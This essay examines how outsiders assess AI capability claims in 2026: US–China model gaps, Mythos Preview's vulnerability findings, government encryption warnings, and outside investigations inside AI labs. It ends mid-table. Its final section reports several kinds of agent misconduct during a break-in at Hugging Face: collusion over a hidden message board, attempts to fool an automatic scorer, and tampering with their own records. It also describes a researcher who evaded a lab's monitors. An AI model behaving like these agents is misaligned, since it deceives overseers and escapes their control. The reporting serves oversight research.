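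K3 was also weaker at cyber tasks than its rank suggested. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model achieved full control of its target in none of 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models averaged 20. It completed the simulated network attack in one run out of ten, compared with six and seven for the two strongest models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the tests compared ability rather than willingness to comply. They did not say how many months K3 trailed the American models, and its overall cyber rating was based on a single benchmark.

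### Three per cent or nine months

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which is worse. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence figure for June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published on 9 October, put the gap at "around 3 percent". Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the lag might be growing to nine months. It cited Artificial Analysis scores of 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a 28% shortfall.

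The estimates that China was 3% behind and 28% behind, made seven weeks apart, differ mostly because they use different scales. New American models explain some of the difference, and Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its tests. A percentage depends on where a scale starts and how close the best models are to its top. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points is about 5% of GPT-5.5's score, but it is also about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which was more than eight months of American progress.

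The nine-month figure is a guess about the effects of tighter rules on chip rental and new defences against copying, not a measurement. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is well within the range of earlier estimates. I wouldn't conclude from this that the gap is clearly widening or closing. CAISI's chart in May showed it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that it looked roughly constant on Artificial Analysis's index.

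### What the intelligence agencies say in public

The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published on 18 March 2026, calls China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The assessment says that China is driving adoption "at scale" with its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, and that the "robust progress" of other powers is challenging American advantages.

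The quoted statements rank China but give no lag in months, chip count, named model or probability. The agencies may well have such figures in classified reports. The public phrase "robust progress" would have been a fair description whether China was two months behind or fourteen, so nobody can check its accuracy. CAISI's estimate of eight months may be wrong, but other testers can dispute it.

### What published weights leave hidden

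Someone with a model's weights can test it on private questions without showing them to the developer, and can retrain it to draw out abilities that prompting misses. They can also repeat the test years later, because nobody can withdraw their copy. AISI says it did not try especially hard to elicit the best performance, so its results probably understate the open models' abilities slightly, but anyone with enough computing power can try to get better results.

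The weights don't reveal how much computing or data went into a model, how many attempts failed, or what the company hasn't released. Unreleased models matter on both sides. If American companies hold a model back for A months and Chinese companies hold theirs back for C months, then

true gap = gap between public models + A − C.

If the public gap is four months, and American developers delay release by four months and Chinese developers by one, the true gap is seven months. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low for this reason. But the figure for the Chinese delay is a guess, and Chinese developers may also keep better models in-house, particularly if they are short of chips to serve them to customers.

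A model's weights do not show whether its developer trained it on another company's outputs, a practice called distillation. The Korea Times reports that in September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber-defence agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on it. A model that sounds like Claude is weak evidence of distillation, because the internet is full of text that Claude wrote. The best evidence is in the usage logs of American companies, so American developers hold the evidence about their Chinese rivals.

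Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, affects estimates of both training cost and the capability gap between Chinese and American models. It makes training look cheaper than it was, because another developer paid for the model that supplied the answers. Part of a Chinese model's ability may also depend on continued access to American models, in which case a small gap today would be weaker evidence of a small gap next year.

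### Estimating compute from chips, power and photographs

When a developer won't disclose its computing power, outsiders can look for physical traces. They usually start with chip sales, because few companies make advanced chips and Nvidia publishes its revenue. Smuggling is the main problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies also rent chips in other Asian countries, which satellite searches of China would miss.

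Satellite photographs can show a data centre's substation and cooling equipment, which limit how much power it can use. An analyst can use that power limit to estimate the number of chips, and then the size of a training run. The inputs below describe an imaginary site.

| Input | Best guess | Could be wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Power the site draws | 60 megawatts | 1.5 |
| Power per chip, including servers and cooling | 1.8 kilowatts | 1.25 |
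| Peak speed per chip | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 1.5 |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 35% | 1.4 |
| Length of the training run | 90 days | 1.5 |
| Share of the site used for the run | 50% | 2 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives about 33,000 chips. Multiplying by the rest gives 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times DeepSeek-V3.

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined factor is about 2.9. Its logarithm is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the individual factors. The run could then have used anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. By Epoch AI's speculative figures, that range runs from less compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to twice as much as GPT-5 used. If the errors are all in the same direction, the combined factor is nearly 12.

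The number of chips is easier to estimate, at 21,000 to 53,000. A photograph is much better evidence of a site's capacity than of how the site was used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that even close measurements of power use could reliably show what a chip is computing. They would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, partly because companies can now spread one training run over many sites. But their scheme relies on China agreeing to let inspectors enter buildings.

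Even a perfect figure for compute wouldn't give capability. V3 itself surprised people because it did so much with so little.

### Who gains from which number

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also enforces the export controls on chips. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The department has an interest in finding that Chinese models lag far behind American ones, because that would suggest its controls are working. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it has published findings that don't help Lutnick's case. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's new model cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven tests.

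Intelligence agencies have some reason to stress a threat, since threats justify budgets, although "most capable competitor" is hardly alarmist. American developers can benefit from claiming either a large lead or a small one, because they want investors to believe that they are well ahead and politicians to believe that they can't afford to slow down. After Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that it showed the danger of excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Only weeks earlier, he had put the American lead at six to nine months. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the industry uses a supposed arms race with China to get weaker safety standards accepted.

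Chinese developers want customers, so they publish flattering benchmarks. In Moonshot's own table, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests, by scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Developers also have an interest in reporting low chip figures, because cheap training is good publicity and admitting to having banned H100s would invite an investigation.

Both supporters and opponents of export controls can use any estimate of the gap between US and Chinese AI. Supporters can say that a wide gap proves the controls work, or that a narrow one proves they need tightening. Opponents can say that a narrow gap proves the controls failed, or that a wide one makes them unnecessary. Someone's support for controls therefore doesn't predict whether their estimate of the gap will lean high or low. It is a better predictor of their estimate of how many chips DeepSeek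 has. Supporters tend to prefer a high number, which attributes DeepSeek's success to hardware that the controls should have stopped. Nvidia wants to keep selling to China, so it has a strong incentive to prefer a low estimate in which the chips were obtained legally.

### Is this another missile gap?

The analogy fits fairly well for what Chinese developers keep hidden. Estimating how many chips a company has from its power and floor space is much like estimating how many missiles a country has from the size of a factory. In both cases, the largest error comes from guessing how much of the capacity is used. People who fear falling behind also have a motive to assume the worst about whatever Chinese companies haven't released.

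The analogy with estimates of Soviet missiles is poor for released models, because outsiders can test them. American analysts in 1959 could not test a Soviet missile, whereas AISI and CAISI had results for Kimi K3 a week after its release. The pressure on estimates isn't always upwards either. The US government's estimate that China was eight months behind was one of the less flattering, while the Air Force always had the highest figure for Soviet missiles. Khlaaf and Myers West add that comparisons with a nuclear arms race are misleading because AI isn't itself a weapon.

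There is also no agreed unit for counting AI capability. Satellites could settle the missile question by counting launchers because everyone agreed on what a launcher was. DeepSeek V4 Pro was under three months behind in mathematics and more than seven months behind at attacking a network, and even someone with complete access to DeepSeek's offices could not reduce those gaps to one number.

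## Cyber capability claims and government warnings in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Outside testers got access to the model, and the software's makers could check the flaws themselves. On 2 December, the US government announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Nobody named the encryption, so outsiders had almost nothing to test.

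### What Anthropic published and withheld

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to large technology companies and open-source maintainers so they could repair their products before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

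Anthropic described a few flaws that software makers had already fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It withheld the others because over 99% still needed fixing and the details would have helped attackers. That is a good reason, but it left readers to judge thousands of findings from a handful that Anthropic had picked.

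For some of the withheld flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Writing a different document that gives the same code is practically impossible, so once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the document and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text existed in April. A hash can't show how serious the flaw is or how many of the model's other reports were wrong.

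Anthropic also had contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. This was useful evidence, but Anthropic paid the reviewers, and 198 is a small fraction of "thousands".

### What the AI Security Institute measured

Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview on the 32-step simulated network attack that it later gave to Chinese models. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

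The jump from Opus 4.6 is good evidence of progress, but the jump from three completions to six is not, because ten attempts are too few. If the two checkpoints had been equally able, the second would still have beaten the first by at least that much about one time in five. Three successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, which matters when using the score to estimate risk. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. But a real company may notice the first failure and lock the attacker out. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

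Anthropic's headline claim was that the model could find unknown flaws in real software, but AISI tested whether it could work its way through a weakly defended network without help. AISI's result and METR's later time horizon estimate of at least 16 hours both made the general claim of a large advance more believable, but neither showed how many of the thousands of claimed flaws were real.

### What sceptics said and what came out later

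AISLE, a company with its own AI security tools, argued that Mythos Preview was less special than it looked. It gave small, cheap models the code containing the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models tested on one of the best-known examples found the flaw.

The experiment shows that non-frontier models can recognise a flaw when given the relevant piece of code, which AISLE had isolated beforehand. In a large program, most of the work is finding the right place to look without raising hundreds of false alarms.

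The makers of the software were better placed to judge, and they reported mixed results. Mozilla said Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Opus 4.6 had found 22 for an earlier version. The two searches probably didn't involve the same effort, so the twelvefold difference doesn't measure how much better the newer model is. But Mozilla had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of vulnerabilities in its own browser.

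A Mythos Preview report on curl, a widely used data-transfer program, listed five confirmed vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. However, other AI tools had already checked curl's code, so there was less left to find.

The best evidence on the full set of claims is Anthropic's own May update on Project Glasswing. By then, reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 open-source software flaws that the model had rated high or critical.

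| Result of the check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | 1,752 | 100% |
| Genuine flaw | 1,587 | 91% |
| Genuine, and really high or critical | 1,094 | 62% |

Most of the flaws were real, but the model overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real ones. That error rate is much higher than the 89% agreement in April would suggest, but the two figures measure different things. The May reviewers looked only at findings the model had rated near the top of the scale, where most mistakes have to be overestimates. The same effect makes the leader of a new benchmark ranking look better than it is.

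Anthropic's claim therefore held up well on the number of flaws but less well on their severity. People who dismissed it as marketing underestimated the model. Others took it to mean that Mythos Preview could break into any well-run company, which neither Anthropic nor AISI had shown.

### The June warning and the classified assessment

Governments soon issued their own warnings. The US National Security Agency (NSA) lists a 22 June statement from the leaders of the "Five Eyes" cyber agencies, who described themselves as "united in our call to action". The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

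Critics can't challenge the agency heads' judgement of urgency the way they can challenge AISI's test report, which gave the number of attempts and steps. They could object, for example, that ten attempts were too few. The five signatures are also weaker evidence than five independent assessments would be, because these countries share intelligence and may well have been looking at much the same evidence, as American and British analysts of Soviet missiles were.

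In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities. Officials with clearance can learn what a model's developer would never publish, and can take defensive steps without telling attackers where to look. Everyone else has to rely on what those officials choose to disclose.

Classification changes what outsiders can infer from a missing test result. In the disclosure models of Grossman and Dye, a missing score is bad news because the developer decides case by case what to show. If the government classifies every result, outsiders can infer nothing about the model from a missing one. The bias returns if somebody picks which results to mention. A company could let it be known that officials had tested its model and raised no objection, and nobody without clearance could check what the officials had found.

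### The lattice findings that outsiders could check

The encryption warning came in the same week as an unrelated Anthropic publication, and many people confused the two.

Most internet traffic relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key while others are listening. RSA, the best-known system, is safe only as long as nobody can quickly find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different hard problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so the US standards institute, NIST, has been publishing post-quantum replacements since 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

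On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by unreleased Claude models, on the mathematics behind those two standards. According to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026), the company said that the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in lattices of this type. The newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, played the result down further, calling the attack's scale "galactic". The attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already infeasible.

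Members of the group also disagreed slightly with the pessimistic interpretation. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, which relays interviews by Fortune, Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said that Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves, and that a less structured type of lattice now looked safer. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM said that researchers might improve the attack but that it remained very far from practical. Daniele Micciancio warned that companies that stopped upgrading because of the attack would be left using RSA, which a much smaller quantum computer could break.

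The cryptographers could reach these conclusions without access to the model because Anthropic had published the mathematics, but they couldn't tell what else the company had found.

### Two texts on the same day

On 2 December the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography in use. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes the agency's judgement that this, alongside quantum computing, "presents a significant threat".

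The same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in a joint statement that, in their current assessment, recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

| | NSA release | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Operators and vendors of national security systems | Industry and the general public |
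| Threat | "significant", together with quantum computing | not "immediate and widespread" |
| Main purpose | Get specific systems replaced | Reassure people, and get companies to cooperate |

MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that these systems handle intelligence, weapons, military command and classified information. The NSA asked their operators for concrete things, such as a list of every vulnerable algorithm and a plan for replacing hardware that can't be updated. The joint statement has little of this. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that it gives no specific timelines or technical requirements. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

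The two texts do not contradict each other. A threat can be significant without being immediate, particularly for secrets that have to last. The mathematician Michele Mosca put this as a simple rule. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until somebody can break it. There is a problem if

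x + y > z.

If a classified report must stay secret for 25 years and the network takes four years to upgrade, an attack that arrives in 20 years is already a problem, because an adversary can copy the traffic today and read it later. The NSA said that adversaries are doing this. If a shop's login code expires in ten minutes, the same attack is no danger if the shop upgrades in time. An official responsible for spies and one responsible for shops could therefore reasonably describe the same evidence differently.

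Both sentences are also vaguer than they look. Ruling out an "immediate and widespread" threat leaves room for one that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but ten years away. "Significant" covers AI discoveries and quantum computers together, so readers can't tell how much of the threat the NSA attributes to AI. Agreed intelligence judgements typically use this kind of wording, which makes it nearly impossible to assess the warning's accuracy later. Unlike the missile estimates, the two texts don't reflect a dispute between agencies, since the NSA put its name to both.

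*NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes a claim to the NSA in its headline that the agency did not make, and readers who saw only that article got a badly skewed picture. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance tells operators to remove several common encryption methods but doesn't claim that anyone has broken or weakened them. None of those methods had approval for national security systems before the guidance.

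### What experts could work out

For three days, independent experts could judge the government warnings only by their wording. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that their most cautious conclusion was that businesses should upgrade quickly even though there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

Others tried to infer what had been discovered. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, who suggested that either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, or the NSA was reacting to the lattice paper. The second explanation was doubtful because the NSA was still recommending lattice-based standards. An unnamed US official also told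 the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

The NSA's guidance also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet upgrade, which is some evidence against the worst rumours. With the best publicly known attack, breaking a 3,072-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work as breaking the common 2,048-bit key. If someone had found a fast method whose work grew only with the cube of the key's length, the longer key would take about 3.4 times (1.5³) as much work to break, and recommending it would be almost pointless. But the NSA has recommended 3,072 bits for older systems for years, and it may have repeated the standard advice to avoid giving anything away.

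Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had more information because he had been briefed. He called it "a big deal" and said he couldn't give all the details yet. Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI were among eight companies that publicly backed the NSA's advice. Their support shows that informed people took the matter seriously, but most of the eight also make or sell the products that everyone would be upgrading.

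### The confirmation of 5 December

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They also said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Both companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

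This settled Carter's question about the lattice paper and narrowed the possibilities to older cryptography. The companies did not say which systems are affected, whether they found the same weakness, or how much easier it makes an attack.

The last omission is by far the most important. By the usual rough estimate, breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, operations. A weakness in the underlying mathematics could mean a shortcut that makes this a thousand times easier, or one that makes it a trillion times easier. The first would be a remarkable piece of mathematics, but a machine doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would still need about 160,000 years to break the key. With the second, the same machine would need about an hour and a half. The companies' reassurance makes the second very unlikely, but outsiders have to rely on the word of the companies and the government.

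The assurances from the agencies and the companies aren't independent. The agencies made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", and the companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the 5 December statements as a coordinated effort to calm people after a week of mixed messages. The reassurance may well be accurate, but everyone offering it had seen evidence that the developers held and wanted to avoid a panic.

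The companies' actions are somewhat better evidence than their statements. OpenAI and Anthropic are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. The move is expensive and disruptive, so the people who know the findings probably think the danger could become practical fairly soon. Quantum computers can't explain all of the hurry. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, notes that Google had moved its recommended deadline forward in March, but only to 2029.

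A company that had fully broken factoring-based encryption could easily prove it without revealing the method, by factoring a large number that outsiders published. It couldn't prove a partial weakness this way, because nobody could yet carry out the attack. The joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic includes no hashes of their findings. Publishing hashes, as Anthropic did for the flaws Mythos Preview found, would let people check later what the companies knew in December.

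### Does secrecy make the findings look better?

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on how people treat secret information about foreign policy. In the first, participants gave more weight to information they believed was secret when recommending what a government should do. In the second, participants read real documents from the State Department and the National Security Council, and rated the information as higher quality when it was described as secret. In the third, participants thought better of other people's national security decisions when those decisions were based on secret information.

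The second experiment is the most informative because the wording was the same, so the label alone must have improved people's opinion of the text.

The rumours that AI laboratories had broken encryption seem to be an example of biased outside estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces how they spread. On 24 November, the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog comment that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers, and that he was "virtually certain" the laboratories had some cryptographic bombshell. He later struck the comment out. On 28 November, an app developer posted that he had heard rumours of a laboratory cracking 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard this from a few people. The laboratories said nothing, and Ciaran Martin, formerly of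 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the whole situation "a clown show".

Anthropic then published its lattice paper, and many people were dismissive. The published and hidden findings were different, so comparing the reactions to them is not a natural experiment on the effect of secrecy. A security researcher has little reason to keep a harmless bug quiet, so the companies may have hidden the other findings because they were more dangerous. If so, people were right to take those findings more seriously. The participants in the psychologists' experiments didn't have this justification, since they could read the documents.

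Aaronson was also right that the laboratories had something, and anyone who dismissed the rumours as hype underestimated what they had. The rumours about fast factoring and cracked RSA remain unconfirmed, and the assessments by the government and the companies count against them. Secrecy therefore gives outsiders fair reason to think a finding matters, but little reason to believe any particular account of it.

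Caputo and colleagues report that Bitcoin fell sharply during the week, but the fall isn't good evidence that investors had been fooled. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures, and a small chance of losing everything is enough to lower its price. An investor could sell while thinking the rumours were probably false.

The third experiment may be the most relevant to the government's warning, because it suggests that people will be too willing to approve of a decision when officials say that secret evidence supports it. That mistake would do fairly little harm in this case, because public evidence about quantum computers already justified the upgrade and the secret findings affected only how fast to do it. The stakes were higher in 2002, when officials used secret evidence on Iraq to support a war.

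## Outside investigators inside AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers read the agents' records. This was far more access than outsiders had in December, when they had to rely on what the companies told them about encryption. Since October, six people from METR have worked inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's.

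### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI picked them and set the dates they could investigate, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms of their access in unusual detail. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises at the end of July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company invited them back for two days in early August. They complained in their second report that the data were incomplete, and in mid-August they returned for two more days and got a fuller set.

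The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted for each other. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. The investigators found that about 1,200 of them had shared an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of those joined the attack.

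The investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents broke in. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. After reading the agents' reasoning, the investigators concluded that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible to do honestly.

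The records also showed that, by dividing up the work, the agents reached milestones that the investigators thought a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Anyone who estimates what these models can do by testing them one at a time will miss this.

Without the investigators, the public would have had little of this evidence. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's own report, points out that the report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning.

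### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood Research, this left out agents' use of unsanctioned message boards during training since May and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. The figure of 1,200 agents therefore covers one message board over a few days and does not show how common such behaviour was at OpenAI.

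The investigators could not run the model that caused most of the damage, an internal prototype that OpenAI had blocked even its own researchers from using. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. METR had said in July that a thorough investigation should establish what motives drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. Transcripts are good evidence of the motives, but finding out how they arose requires experiments on the model, such as giving it the same task with a different scorer and seeing whether it still cheats.

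*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers give investigators activity logs, information about the agents' tools, and documentation of the system and access to it. By that standard, OpenAI provided ample logs but much less system documentation and access.

The investigators also had too much to read. With three people and six days, each would have had to read about 72 very long transcripts a day. They gave most of the reading to AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. In one case, discussed in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, an AI reader described an agent's malicious code submission without making clear that the submission was deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first had been too harsh. The investigators found no sign that either had misled them on purpose, but an error like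 this makes misbehaviour look milder than it was.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also tampered with the record, making it look as if it ran one command when it ran another. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to notice. The investigators may have missed better-hidden ones, so 7% is a minimum.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had cut nothing else important to their conclusions.

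That statement helps with a problem described in Dye's model of disclosure, in which silence misleads people because they can't tell whether anything is missing. OpenAI let three people who had read the unredacted transcripts tell readers whether it had cut anything important from the report. Their statement doesn't cover evidence they never received, and they acknowledge that their data missed a small part of the agents' messages and activity.

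One commenter complained that the investigation was far too narrow. That is right, because readers could easily conclude that the problem was smaller than it was. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse the investigators access next time. That is less persuasive as an objection to the findings themselves, several of which embarrassed OpenAI.

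### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. It comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses the company's own models to rate how independently Claude does the work. The 26% is the share they rated AL4, the level at which Claude leads and people supervise.

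A share above a cut-off can jump after ordinary progress, so a rise from 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. Suppose Claude's independence varies from one piece of work to the next along a bell curve, with 1% of the work above the cut-off. If the whole curve moves up by 1.7 standard deviations, 26% will be above it. A second move of the same size would bring the share to 85%, and a third to almost 100%. The index would rise sharply and then level off, even though Claude improved at a constant rate.

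A more obvious worry is that Claude rated Claude's work. The low February figure is some reassurance, since a rater that called everything "led by Claude" would have given a high figure then too, assuming Anthropic used the same rater and instructions both times. But a generous rater makes most of its mistakes on borderline work, and there was probably much more of that by August. If half of the August work fell just short of AL4 and the rater wrongly promoted a quarter of it to AL4, 12.5 of the 26 points would be errors.

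Outsiders would need access to the work to test this figure, but the test would take fairly little effort. They could rate 200 randomly chosen pieces without seeing Claude's ratings. Their estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 points, small enough to tell 26% from 13.5%.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic found in its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

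The two findings fit together. If AI did a share f of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f).

With f at 26%, the speedup factor is 1.35. If Claude also helped people do the remaining 74% of the work 1.3 times as fast, the factor would be about 1.8. In practice, people still spend time supervising the work that Claude leads, which lowers the factor. Someone who heard only the 26% figure might well overestimate how much faster Anthropic's research had become.

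The 1.9 that METR's investigators at Anthropic found is how much faster the models' test scores were rising, which is different from what either of these numbers measures. Extra computing power can make scores rise faster even if AI does none of the research.

### What METR's reviews could check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. Anthropic presents its evidence and argument, and METR looks for weaknesses in them rather than building its own case.

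For the first review, in October 2025, METR saw existing internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. For another review, in March 2026, it read the complete report on sabotage risk and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including how much the company had removed (METR, 2026). This let readers learn whether the redacted passages mattered without seeing them.

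The May 2026 review examined Anthropic's claim, in its February report, that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. The reviewers could also draw on material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version of that report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

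METR could test whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, and it seems to have got the company to change its text. But it could not examine evidence that Anthropic had never collected, and it could easily have missed an internal document that the company didn't mention.

Such evidence is getting harder to collect. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review but had not. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's report, on 20 October and 5 November, the second of which covers automated research.

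METR gets stronger evidence when it runs its own tests inside a company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered their notes and brainstorming, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. In October, METR and Redwood published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses.

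### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise within days. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company staff watch the evaluators work.

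Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its terms ten days later. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
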